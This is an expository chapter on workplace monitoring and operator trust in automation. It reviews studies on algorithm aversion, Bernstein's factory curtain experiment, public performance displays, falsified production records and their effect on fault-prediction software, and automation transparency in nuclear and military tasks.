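### Interpreting the data together

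Operators who can see the records may still not know what the records mean. Each crew on a machine knows different things about it, so by working together the crews may be able to explain records that no single crew could.

A crew can lose more production to a problem than another crew does and still have fewer stops in an accurate log. Suppose a mill logs six stops a week on the day shift and twelve on the night shift, which makes the night crew look worse. When the crews compare notes, they find that both have trouble with pulp building up on a roll. Six times a week, the night crew stops the machine for eight minutes to clean it. This explains all of the crew's extra stops and loses 48 minutes of production. The day crew, also six times a week, slows the machine to half speed for 20 minutes and cleans the roll while it runs. This loses the equivalent of 60 minutes of production, but the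 system does not count it as a stop.

*Can Workplace Tracking Ever Empower?* (Holten Møller et al., 2021) describes a study at a large hospital where employees wore sensor badges for two weeks. The researchers joined the team analyzing the data, then took the results back to the employees in a series of workshops, where employees could question what the data appeared to show. The researchers call this "collective sensemaking".

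They worried that tracking data, and errors in it, could harm people's job security or pay. Sensor data is prone to such errors because it records movement and contact but not the reasons for them. Two badges might be close together for ten minutes because their wearers are treating a patient or waiting for the same elevator. An analyst usually can't tell which, though the wearers can.

The researchers concluded that workplace studies should combine large datasets with close knowledge of the work, partly to offset the weak position of the people being tracked. That seems right, but the workshops show only that employees can help interpret the data. The published summary reports no measure of whether employees relied on the data more appropriately afterwards. The researchers also did much of the organizing for the discussion, which a busy plant would have to do itself.

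Interpreting data together carries a risk that viewing it privately does not. To explain the extra stops, the night crew has to describe how it works in front of colleagues, and perhaps managers. If managers later use the explanation against the crew, it will probably say less at the next meeting. The day crew also takes a risk, because its slowdowns were invisible until someone mentioned them.

### Being able to change the output

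Operators can also gain some control over what a system recommends. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether such control makes people more willing to use a forecast they know is imperfect.

Participants estimated real high school students' percentile scores on a math test and earned more for accurate estimates. They had nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants learned that it was off by 17.5 points on average. Most had to choose in advance whether to use the model's estimates or only their own. The experimenters varied how far people who chose the model could change its estimates.

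| Changes allowed | University laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% chose the model | 47% chose the model |
| Up to 2 points each | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 points each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 points each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |

The laboratory experiment had 288 participants and the online one had 816. In both, participants used the model substantially more when they could change its forecasts, but the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. A limit of two points raised use about as much as a limit of ten, even though the model was usually off by 17.5 points. Participants who could change each forecast by up to ten points changed it by an average of five.

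A third experiment, with 818 people, examined what happened after they had used the model and seen their results. In the first round, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and others could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied. For the second round, everyone could choose a method, and the average errors were:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error |
|---|---|
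| Own forecasts only | 24.5 points |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 points |
| Model, with changes of up to 10 points | 17.9 points |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 points |

The small difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so the limited changes did not measurably improve the forecasts. Allowing them helped because more people then chose to use the model. The errors in this table and the choices from the laboratory experiment can be combined to give a rough illustration. If 32% of people use an unchangeable model and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is about 22.5 points. If 76% use a model they can change by up to ten points, the average error falls to about 19.5. Nearly all of that improvement comes from more people using the model.

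Being able to adjust the forecasts also made some people more willing to use the model unchanged later. In the second round, 30% of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept it. Dietvorst and colleagues point out a possible reason that has little to do with control. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they got no feedback on how poor theirs would have been.

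The effect also occurred with human forecasts. Letting participants make small changes to another person's forecasts raised the share who chose to use them from 21% to 41%. In the same experiment, the share rose from 46% to 69% for the model's forecasts.

In signal detection terms, these experiments biased people toward accepting the model's advice, with little sign of improving their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad. Accepting more advice improved accuracy because the model was better than the participants. If the model had been worse, the same small degree of control might have led people to accept bad forecasts. A supplier could even add a nearly useless adjustment to get operators to accept software they had good reason to reject.

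Unlike these participants, plant operators often have information that the model lacks. Suppose fault-prediction software predicts that a roll will fail in 14 days and lets the crew move the date by two days. This may be enough if the crew thinks the forecast is a little pessimistic, but it is useless if a mechanic replaced the bearing yesterday and the software's records still list the old one, because the crew then needs to reject the forecast completely. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm does not.

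In that case, the crew would do better to enter the new bearing in the record than to move the forecast date by two days. The software would then have the right starting point for all later predictions, not just this one. The maintenance planner could also see why the forecast changed, which a moved date would not show.

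## Can making work more visible give managers worse information?

Managers may learn less when they watch more closely, because workers who fear blame or higher targets may change how they work while somebody is watching, or record what managers want to see.

### What workers hid on a phone assembly line

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied this question at what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China. Its managers had tried to make everything visible. They could see across the huge open floors, hat colors showed each person's role, and whiteboards and computers displayed each line's output.

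Bernstein placed three students who had grown up in China on the lines as ordinary workers. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Over eleven working days, the students collected about 800 hours of observations, dictating them into recorders during their breaks. Their co-workers quickly taught them a "ton of little tricks" for working faster, then told them not to use them when managers or customers came near.

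| Task | While somebody watched | The rest of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-code stickers | Stick them on one at a time, then scan each board | Scan the whole roll first, then stick them on with one hand |
| Inspecting phones | Compare each one with a model | Check two at once |
| Gloves | Wear a full pair | Wear one, or cut off the fingertips |
| Staffing | One worker at each station | 17 workers at 13 stations |

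One student judged the sticker shortcut to be at least four times as fast as the official method. When important visitors came, someone led the extra workers away to a rest area. Workers who carried materials between lines passed on warnings, and the colored hats made managers easy to spot from a distance.

The factory paid a flat rate for each shift, so workers earned nothing extra by working faster. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and workers hid their methods because explaining them was hard and risky. A former line leader said that workers knew what worked well but "don't have the kind of data they want." If a problem arose while workers were departing from procedure, managers would blame the departure, even when the crew was using it to deal with the problem.

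This gave managers a false idea of what the work required. One worker said that when the factory raised an hourly target, engineers and line leaders helped until the line reached it, and then left. The workers on the line sometimes needed extra people to keep up, and had to hide them. A manager who counted one worker per station would have concluded that 13 people could do the work of 17, and might have set the next target on that basis.

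The hourly output on the whiteboards was also unreliable. One student noticed that a worker wrote 240 for every hour without looking at the count on the computer. Another worker said that managers would come over to complain if the actual figure differed from the target, and that the line always made enough by the end of the day. If so, the daily total was about right even though the hourly figures were invented.

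Line leaders knew about the shortcuts but pretended not to see them when their own supervisors were present. Bernstein cites a similar case from Melville Dalton's 1959 study, in which managers whose superiors had ordered them to make surprise inspections telephoned ahead with the time and route.

Bernstein also saw output fall when managers supervised a line closely. Managers may be more likely to visit a line that is already in trouble, so he needed an experiment to test whether supervision caused the drop.

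### The curtain experiment

Bernstein returned ten months later with two new students, planning to make some lines more visible. While the factory was putting up a curtain between two lines, a worker said they could be much more productive with curtains all the way around, so he tested her idea instead.

By then the lines were making data cards that connected laptops to mobile networks. About 16 lines ran a day shift and a night shift, which gave 32 line-shifts. Bernstein picked two lines at random, and for five months both of their shifts worked behind curtains. The other 28 line-shifts carried on as before. The factory's computer system recorded how many defect-free units each line made per hour.

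| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 curtained line-shifts | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| 28 other line-shifts | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The last column gives a difference-in-differences estimate. Output on the open lines fell by 0.9 units an hour, which is roughly what would have happened on the curtained lines without curtains. Output on the curtained lines rose by 24.0 units an hour, so the estimated effect is 24.0 − (−0.9) = 24.9 units an hour, or about 12% of their earlier output. The computer system recorded these counts, so the 240 here is a real average, unlike the 240s on the whiteboards.

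Models that allow for lasting differences between lines give a smaller gain of 14.5 to 16.7 units, or about 7% to 8%. These estimates are probably more reliable, because the number of lines running changed from day to day, so a simple average may partly compare different sets of lines. Bernstein describes the improvement as being as large as 10–15%, which is toward the top of the range his results support.

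A bigger weakness is that only two lines were treated. Even with thousands of hourly readings, a good line leader or a well-maintained tester on one of them could account for much of the gain. Bernstein partly dealt with this by reducing each line-shift to one average before the curtains and one after. This gave an estimate of 21.2 units with a standard error of 9.6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 40 units. The check still treats two shifts on the same line as separate cases, although they shared equipment.

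A stricter test would calculate how often two lines picked at random would have pulled ahead this far without any curtains. There are 120 ways to choose two lines from 16, so if the curtained pair gained more than every other pair, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 120. That would be fairly strong evidence that the curtains helped, but the published averages don't show whether the curtained pair gained the most.

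No other researchers seem to have repeated the experiment or re-analyzed its data. Bernstein also could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the busy season arrived and then the factory changed its products. The result is plausible and the method was careful, but the evidence comes from two lines in one factory.

### Were the workers responding to being studied?

People sometimes work harder just because they know researchers are studying them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Putting a curtain around a production line could easily make its workers feel special.

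The night shift's results help rule out feeling studied as the cause of the gain. The night shift used the same curtained space as the day shift, but its workers believed the curtains were "for something that the day shift was doing," so any gain from feeling studied should have been small at night. Subtracting the change on the open lines as before gives a gain of about 17 units on the day shift and 33 on the night shift.

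This check is good but imperfect, because crews swapped between days and nights roughly every month, so the people who thought the curtains were for the day shift soon worked that shift themselves. Bernstein also followed each crew through the swaps, and both sets of crews gained about 26 units. The large gain at night is also slightly odd. If fewer managers walked the floor at night, as in many factories, the curtain would have blocked less observation then.

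### What the curtain hid

The curtain hid what workers did but not how much they produced. Engineers could still follow each line's performance electronically, and when a line went down they arrived as quickly as before. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output in their monthly report, and many people then went behind the curtain to see what was different.

The experiment does not show that monitoring output harms production, because the electronic count ran on every line, curtained or not, and there was no line without it for comparison. The workers behind the curtains wanted more of this data. They moved the whiteboard outside, where they kept filling it in with smooth, on-target figures, and put the true count on screens inside so everyone could see whether the line was on schedule. Later they asked for a larger screen.

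The workers attributed the gain about equally to three things. They could adjust the line when something went wrong, for instance by moving to a neighboring station to clear a backlog. They could try out lasting improvements before having to defend them, and the students counted 16 such experiments in the first week. They were also interrupted less, both by managers and by passers-by who stopped to chat and play with the data cards. Part of the benefit therefore had little to do with secrecy, and a factory might get it just by keeping visitors away.

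One improvement began on the first day. The software at the test stations showed its error messages in English, which most workers couldn't read, so they had to stop and wait for an engineer. A line supporter, who helped to run the line, asked the workers to copy the messages, had an engineering manager translate them, and posted the translations beside the computers. Some messages meant little more than "try again." Workers could then fix these problems themselves, while the computer system still reported the problems to the engineers.

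In a paper mill, the nearest equivalent to removing the curtain would be a camera that records every movement around the machine. A production monitoring system that counts reels and stoppages is closer to the electronic count that every line in the experiment had. Some systems fall in between. A log that shows a crew ran the machine at half speed for 20 minutes reveals something about the crew's methods as well as its output.

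Process plants also have more reason than the factory to worry about hidden methods. The factory checked each data card for defects, so a shortcut that ruined the product would have shown up in the results. But a plant crew that bypasses a safety device may get excellent results for years before an accident, and the output records would not show the risk.

### When colleagues can see each other's results

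Many plants display each person's or crew's results instead of hiding work behind a curtain. The meta-analyses of monitoring found no clear overall gain in performance. Field studies of displayed results suggest this may be partly because gains in some places cancel out losses in others.

Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2015), in *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, ran an experiment at an American transportation company that was fitting its trucks with recorders. The experiment covered 143 sites and about 5,000 drivers. At some sites, drivers learned only their own scores. Other sites posted everyone's scores each week, by name or employee number.

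Posting the scores had no measurable effect on average. But the company was partway through a program to replace an individualistic culture with one of teamwork, and the effect of posting names depended on whether a site had started the program. One of the scores was the gap between a truck's actual miles per gallon and what it could have achieved on that route. Compared with private scores, lists of names widened this gap by about 10% at sites that had started the program. At the other sites, they narrowed it by about 4%, a change too small to confirm. Lists of employee numbers made no measurable difference at either kind of site.

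The effect on fuel was small. A truck that gets 6.5 miles per gallon when 7.0 is possible has a gap of about 7%, and widening that gap by a tenth lowers its mileage only to about 6.45. The company also did not choose the teamwork sites at random, and they tended to be larger. The results were similar when Blader and colleagues compared only well-matched sites, so size is less likely to explain the results.

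The decline came largely from good drivers. In Microeconomic Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture*, the same researchers report that the best quarter of drivers at teamwork sites cut their effort after the lists went up. They think these drivers didn't want to make their teammates look bad. The company stopped posting the lists when it saw the results. If the researchers' explanation is right, the lists also gave managers worse information, because the top scores no longer showed how well a good driver could do.

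Something similar seems to happen among plant operators. Shang, Abernethy and Hung, in *Group Identity, Performance Transparency, and Employee Performance*, compared three groups in a Chinese state-owned company. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Can Corporate Transparency Inhibit Worker Productivity?* (2020), the groups were three shifts, totaling 94 employees, who inspected, operated and maintained equipment at a power plant. Employees on two shifts were shown everyone's monthly results, while those on the third were shown only their own.

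On the shifts that shared results, able workers who identified strongly with their group performed worse than able workers who did not, while less able workers who identified strongly performed better than those who did not. Workers who identified strongly seemed to be moving toward average performance. On the one shift that kept results private, able workers who identified strongly performed better. Because there was only one such shift, something else about it, such as its supervisor, could explain the difference.

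Public results can also help people learn. *Public Relative Performance Feedback in Complex Service Systems* (Song, Tucker and colleagues, 2015) studied two hospital emergency departments, one of which switched from telling doctors privately how quickly they worked to making the results public. Productivity rose by 8.6%, or by 10.9% in the final version of the study, *Closing the Productivity Gap* (2018), with no measurable loss of quality. The slowest doctors improved most. Both departments were already sharing tips on managing patients, and public scores showed doctors whose tips were worth copying. Song and colleagues found this a better explanation than pride in a high rank or shame at a low one. But with only two departments, other changes in either one could have contributed to the result.

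Healio's *Peer comparison interventions increase physician burnout* (2022) describes a five-month experiment with another group of doctors. Nearly 200 primary care doctors received monthly emails about their preventive care, and some of the emails compared them with colleagues. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the comparison failed to improve their performance and made them less satisfied with their jobs. Doctors who see only their rank may not learn how to improve.

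The effect also depends on how well the number captures the work. In late 2012, an Indian clothing factory put devices on three of its twelve lines that counted each worker's output and showed it to the worker and to managers in real time. Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, found that the counters raised productivity in simple work (making pants) and lowered it in complex work (making jackets). The factory did not tie the counts to pay or discipline. Workers treated the count as a private game against themselves, which motivated them when the number reflected what they did and discouraged them when it missed much of it.

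| Study | What became more or less visible | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Workers' actions, less visible to outsiders | Rose |
| Blader and colleagues | Drivers' scores, by name | Fell at teamwork sites, may have risen slightly at others |
| Shang and colleagues | Operators' monthly results | Moved toward the middle among those who identified with the group |
| Song and colleagues | Doctors' speed, with tips already shared | Rose, most among the slowest |
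| Ranganathan and Benson | Each worker's live count | Rose in simple work, fell in complex work |

These studies differ in too many ways to show which feature explains their results. Still, none contradicts the curtain experiment, because none made workers' methods more visible to managers. Bernstein cites research by Mas and Moretti on supermarket cashiers, who worked faster when a faster colleague was in direct sight. His curtains left the workers on each line in full view of one another.

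A mill that wants crews to learn from each other would probably do better to show which crew has solved a problem, and how, than to post a ranking. Running a paper machine is also complex work, closer to making jackets than pants. A crew that slows down to protect a worn roll may be doing its job well and still rank last in tons per hour.

### How false entries reach software

A manager who doubts the figures on a whiteboard can go and look at the production line, but software trained on the same figures has no way to check them unless someone builds one.

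When workers smooth the output they report, they remove the information that fault-prediction software needs. Suppose a line makes 180 units in one hour because a machine is starting to fail, then 300 in the next. If a worker records 240 for both hours, the total is correct, but the record no longer contains a slow hour. Software that looks for vibration patterns before slow hours will therefore find nothing.

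Recording false reasons for stops does a different kind of damage. Suppose worn felts cause 40 stops a month on a paper machine, 20 on each shift. The night crew codes all of its stops correctly. The day crew, with managers nearby, codes 15 of its 20 as "sheet break" to avoid questions.

| | Felt stops that happened | Felt stops in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 20 | 5 |
| Night shift | 20 | 20 |
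| Total | 40 | 25 |

The maintenance planner sees 25 felt stops instead of 40 and may put off replacing the felts. Software trained on the record wrongly predicts that felts fail four times as often at night as during the day. Collecting another year of data won't help if the day crew keeps using the wrong code, because the errors all skew the record in the same direction.

The record also makes software look less accurate than it is. If a program correctly predicted all 40 felt stops, an engineer checking it against the record would count 15 of its warnings as false alarms. Retraining it on that record would teach it to give fewer warnings during the day. The day crew would then see it miss stops they knew the felt had caused, and would have good reason to trust it less. They might also enter the codes even less carefully.

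The studies document the false entries but not the damage to software. That damage is a fairly safe inference, because software that learns from recorded causes can't identify a cause that nobody recorded unless another source reveals it. False reporting also happens outside factories. Ranganathan and Benson cite research on college rankings in which some schools misrepresented how many of their graduates had found jobs.

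Automatic counting solves part of the problem. The phone factory's computers had the true hourly output, and anyone who compared it with the whiteboards would have seen the difference. A line that makes exactly 240 units every hour is suspicious even without that comparison. But the recorded reasons for stops still depend on what the crew is willing to write.

Letting colleagues see the entries might help, but it could also backfire. Shang and colleagues cite one study in which openness about results reduced misreporting and another in which it led to collusion. The situation on the phone lines was closer to collusion, because the workers knew the whiteboard was wrong and keeping it wrong protected all of them.

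## Does showing how automation works lead to better reliance?

Operators can misjudge automation if they see its results but not its goal or its reasons. Designers try to prevent this by showing operators both, which is called system transparency. In most experiments, transparency has improved people's decisions somewhat, though it has often done more to help them accept good advice than to help them catch bad advice.

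### What a transparent display adds

Suppose the moisture controller on a paper machine starts opening the steam valve while the moisture reading is still on target. An ordinary display shows the reading and the valve position, so the controller appears to be over-drying good paper. A transparent display might add the following:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Hold moisture at 6% |
| Current action | Opening the steam valve from 52% to 58% |
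| Reason | A heavier grade will reach the dryers in 40 seconds |
| Limits | The scanner measures the sheet only after drying, so corrections come late |
| Expected result | Moisture may drift for ten minutes, then return to 6% |

An operator who sees the reason for the controller's action can check it. If the crew has just canceled the grade change, the controller is using outdated information and the operator should take over. The expected result shows how long to wait. If moisture is still off target after 15 minutes, something other than the grade change is probably wrong.

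The word "transparent" can be confusing because in fields such as computer networking it often means almost the opposite of "visible". In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, which makes automation visible, from "seeing-through" transparency, which hides it so well that people seem to deal with the task directly. A car's electronic stability control is transparent in the second sense. It corrects a loss of grip silently, and a display of how it does this would probably just distract the driver.

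Hiding automation can be disastrous when people have to step in. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply during takeoff. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed a steep angle. Boeing expected MCAS to work reliably in the background, so it left the software out of the flight manual and pilots' training for the new model. In two fatal accidents, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, and the pilots fought a system they could not see or understand.

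Skraaning and colleagues take the accidents as a warning about hidden automation, but they don't conclude that designers should show everything, since that would overload people. They leave open how to choose between hiding and showing it. One reasonable test is what the operator would have to do if a sensor failed. An operator who would have to take over within a minute needs to see what the automation is doing before the failure.

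### The three-level model

In 2014 Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed what became the dominant scheme for deciding what to show, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The model has a level of information for each:

- Level 1 covers the automation's goal and what it is doing now.
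- Level 2 adds its reasons, including the constraints it works under.
- Level 3 adds the result it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, gives the example of a display for a robot that travels with soldiers. The display showed the robot's current resources at Level 1, its priorities at Level 2, and at Level 3 how its choices would affect its resources later.

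The moisture controller's limits are harder to assign to a level. The scanner's delay is a constraint, which suggests Level 2, but it also makes the outcome uncertain, which suggests Level 3. Two designers could therefore follow the model faithfully and build different displays.

Skraaning and colleagues' main objection is that researchers apply the model's levels inconsistently. They found that researchers had put different information at the same level, and that some displays showed information at the wrong level or at several levels. Even the laboratory that promoted the model applied the levels differently from one design to another. So when an experiment finds that Level 3 helps, other designers can't easily tell what to copy.

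Skraaning and colleagues also found the evidence for the model weak. Task performance sometimes improved from level to level as predicted, but not always. Most results on workload were too weak to confirm, any effects on situation awareness were small, and some gains in trust appeared only in particular parts of an experiment. They wanted studies to include a baseline display without any of the levels, and concluded that it was too early to accept the model as a proven design framework.

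Another problem is that researchers usually tested the model by comparing Level 1 with Levels 1 and 2 together, and then with all three. If the display with all three levels works best, the reason could be the predictions or simply the larger amount of information. A plant can still use the model as a checklist of what an operator might want to know, but the research gives little reason to assume that a Level 3 display will work better than a Level 2 display.

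### Three experiments with nuclear crews

The tests closest to real plant work used licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three such experiments.

The first two dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and interlocks. An interlock blocks an unsafe action, for instance by stopping a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed. In the third, automation carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant, while the crew supervised and stepped in when necessary. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes the displays and results:

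| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Ran individual components | Carried out start-up procedures for the whole plant |
| What the transparent version added | Automatic activity shown beside each component, detailed displays for controllers and programs, and spoken messages | Two separate displays with the current step, alerts, planned actions and history |
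| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting abnormal changes in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Achieving goals, such as completing a start-up | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better only in experiment 2 | No difference |

The component displays might help by saving operators time. If a pump stops because an interlock has tripped, an ordinary display may show only that the pump has stopped. The operator might then waste time trying to restart it or looking for a fault in the motor. A message about the interlock beside the pump, where the operator is already looking, avoids this.

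Explaining why something had failed also seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, situation awareness improved when spoken messages gave both the failure and its reason, but not when they left out the reason. However, the experiment measured awareness with a questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suggest may partly capture people's confidence in their own awareness, so the faster responses and better detection are firmer evidence.

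In the third experiment, operators with the extra displays were worse at noticing abnormal changes and checked system information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues think these crews may have lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite this research as evidence that visible automation can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Crews without the extra displays had to work out what the automation was doing from temperatures, pressures and flows, which may have kept their attention on the readings where trouble would appear.

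Several things changed between the second and third experiments, so comparing the two cannot show which change mattered. The automation did more, the crew's role was different, and the new information was mostly on separate screens. The separate screens probably do not fully explain the result, because the first two experiments also included some dedicated displays. The obvious next test would be to show the automation's current step beside the pump or valve it is operating. If crews still missed changes in the plant, the problem would lie more in supervising this kind of automation than in where the information appears.

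Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency works for component-level automation, but designers should be cautious about extending it to automation that acts more independently. Their caution is justified, though it rests on one experiment with one design. It matters for AI because a plant where an AI system carries out a procedure will resemble the third experiment more than the first two.

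### Does transparency help people judge advice?

The nuclear experiments measured how crews handled the plant, but not how well they told good recommendations from bad ones. Researchers have mostly studied that skill by giving students a military task in which a computer recommends which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports one of the clearer experiments, in which 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. On each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, such as a drone and a boat. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of each factor varied, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could change how a vehicle scored. A computer recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the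 time.

For half the missions, students saw mainly the vehicles' scores and how heavily the computer had weighted them. For the other half, they also saw bar graphs of its calculations, with a symbol for each condition it had included. When the computer had left out the rain, the graph had no rain symbol. When it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the wrong number was visible.

The errors were therefore visible, but the students rejected wrong advice no more often than before. They accepted right advice more often, made correct decisions faster, reported slightly less workload, and rated the system higher for trust and usability.

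The following invented figures show how this pattern affects the signal detection measures. Suppose a student judges 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right.

| | Right ones accepted (of 75) | Wrong ones accepted (of 25) | Correct decisions | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparency | 56 | 10 | 71 | 0.92 | −0.21 |
| More transparency | 62 | 10 | 77 | 1.19 | −0.34 |

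In the experiment, sensitivity rose because the gap between the two acceptance rates widened, and bias moved toward agreement because the students accepted more advice overall. They did not measurably accept more wrong advice, so the greater bias toward agreeing is not evidence that they became gullible.

A display like this could therefore help a mill where crews keep rejecting good fault predictions, but it would do little for one where crews follow predictions they should question.

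The students were not doing plant work. They had no process to control, no other task to do at the same time and no equipment to damage. They also learned after every mission whether the computer had been right, while an operator who replaces a roll early may never find out whether it would have failed.

### When an explanation makes people agree

Other experiments with the vehicle task have found a similar tendency. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, transparency improved sensitivity in two earlier studies from the same research group, but mostly because people accepted more correct advice. It also increased their bias toward agreeing. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and they rejected less of the wrong advice.

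Confirming advice may take less effort than checking it. An operator who sees bars on a graph that support the recommendation may look no further. To notice a missing rain symbol, the operator has to know that it should be there, which means comparing the graph with the map. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found some support for this explanation. Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew the system was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Participants may not have looked closely at the graphs when they expected the system to be right.

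This is a problem for plants, which rarely keep a system that is often wrong. Transparency is most needed to expose the few errors a good system makes, but people may be least inclined to look for them.

Explaining why a system might make mistakes can also lead people to trust it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. Learning the reason increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

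Part of that effect is desirable. Suppose an engineer explains that an inspection camera mistakes dust for holes in the paper. The crew can then keep trusting the camera on clean days despite its false flags on dusty ones. But the explanation should also make them trust its flags less when there is dust. If they conclude only that the engineers understand the problem, they will trust the camera more in all conditions, and their trust will match its reliability less well.

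### Explaining the method beforehand

A plant can also explain a system during training instead of changing the screen. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with 72 students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions.

The students had learned a navigation rule that they should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship. Sometimes a left turn was safer, and the computer recommended it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the computer's method ignored the rule, and people followed its correct advice to turn left only 48% of the time. In the new experiment, the researchers built the rule into the method and told the students so, and the students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time. They could reasonably infer that the computer had a good reason when it went against the rule.

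Students in the new experiment also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85% in the earlier one. This is the ideal combination, but it is weak evidence that explanation helps, because the researchers changed the method as well as the instructions and compared two separate experiments. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations. Students in the new experiment followed correct turn advice 72% of the time, hardly more often than wrong advice, so they were still poor at telling the two apart.

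An explanation like this would take a plant little effort to provide. Operators often have rules of their own, such as never raising steam just before a grade change, and they may reject software that doesn't seem to account for them. They are right to be suspicious if the software leaves such a rule out, but if it includes the rule, telling them so gives them a fair reason to reconsider.

### Do confidence ratings help?

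A fault prediction might come with a confidence rating, such as "90% confident" or "60% confident". Such a rating seems ideal for calibrating trust because it shows operators when to be careful.

In the vehicle experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw a confidence label on every recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the advice was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Students understood the labels and used them. When the label read "somewhat confident", they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. They also took longer and reported more workload with this label. Overall, students with labels did no better than students without them. The labels also did not help students make better use of the graphs, although a low rating might have prompted a closer look.

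One reason is that the labels gave people little reason to change their decisions. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following unless a person has evidence against it. The next table compares two simple policies in three experiments, assuming both kinds of error matter equally. In the icing experiment, a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots received advice about ice on an aircraft. The table's figures for this experiment assume that high and low ratings came up equally often.

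| Task | Right at higher rating | Right at lower rating | Correct if people follow everything | Correct if they reject the lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft icing | 89% | 25% | 57% | 82% |
| Vehicle assignment | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Ship steering | 85% | 58% | 75% | 69% |

In the icing experiment, the ratings separated advice that was usually right from advice that was usually wrong, and the pilots benefited. In the other two experiments, even the lower-rated advice was usually right, and people did not benefit.

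A careful person could still gain a little from the vehicle labels by rejecting "somewhat confident" advice on less contrary evidence. But for someone with a sensitivity of 1, ideal use of the labels would raise correct decisions only from about 78% to 80%, and overreacting to the lower label could easily erase that gain.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft offer another possible reason why their labels did not help, although graded alarms had helped in earlier experiments. People in the alarm experiments had a second task, so they had less time to check and more need of a shortcut than the students in the label study, who could study every recommendation. This explanation and the previous one could both be right.

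The ship-steering figures come from the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, with 56 students. Half saw a percentage rating beside each recommendation. The ratings made no measurable difference to how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the system. The ratings were also misleading. Recommendations on the easiest problems were always right but were rated 75% to 80%, while those on the hardest were right about 59% of the time and were rated 65% to 69%. Students in both groups followed the advice less often on the harder problems, so they seem to have noticed the difficulty without the ratings.

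As with alarms, the useful cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly accepting a recommendation does twice as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, a recommendation is worth following only when it is right more than two-thirds of the time. A 60% rating would then be a good reason to reject the recommendation, or at least to check it. Before adding ratings to a screen, a plant should therefore find out whether they would change what operators do, and whether recommendations rated 60% are right 60% of the time on its own machines.

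### What the reviews found

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues is fairly favorable to transparency. They sorted the 17 studies by the task participants had to do.

| People's task | Studies | Overall pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, with no measured rise in workload |
| Supervise automation and step in | 5 | Mostly better performance, but not in the third nuclear experiment |
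| Watch automation only | 6 | Unclear, and most studies did not measure performance |

Only two of the 17 studies found higher workload, although designers often worry that extra information will overload people. In one of the two, the increase was mainly in reading. In three of the studies on proposals, people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones. The tendency to agree is therefore a risk of transparency but not inevitable.

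Van de Merwe and colleagues could not estimate how large the benefits are because the studies reported their statistics too differently to combine. Their review mostly describes which results went up or down, so a study with 10 people may look as informative as one with 176. About half the studies were military, 12 used people without expertise in the task, and only one took place in a nuclear control room. The review also covered only peer-reviewed articles, which could make transparency look better than it is if researchers publish fewer studies that find no effect.

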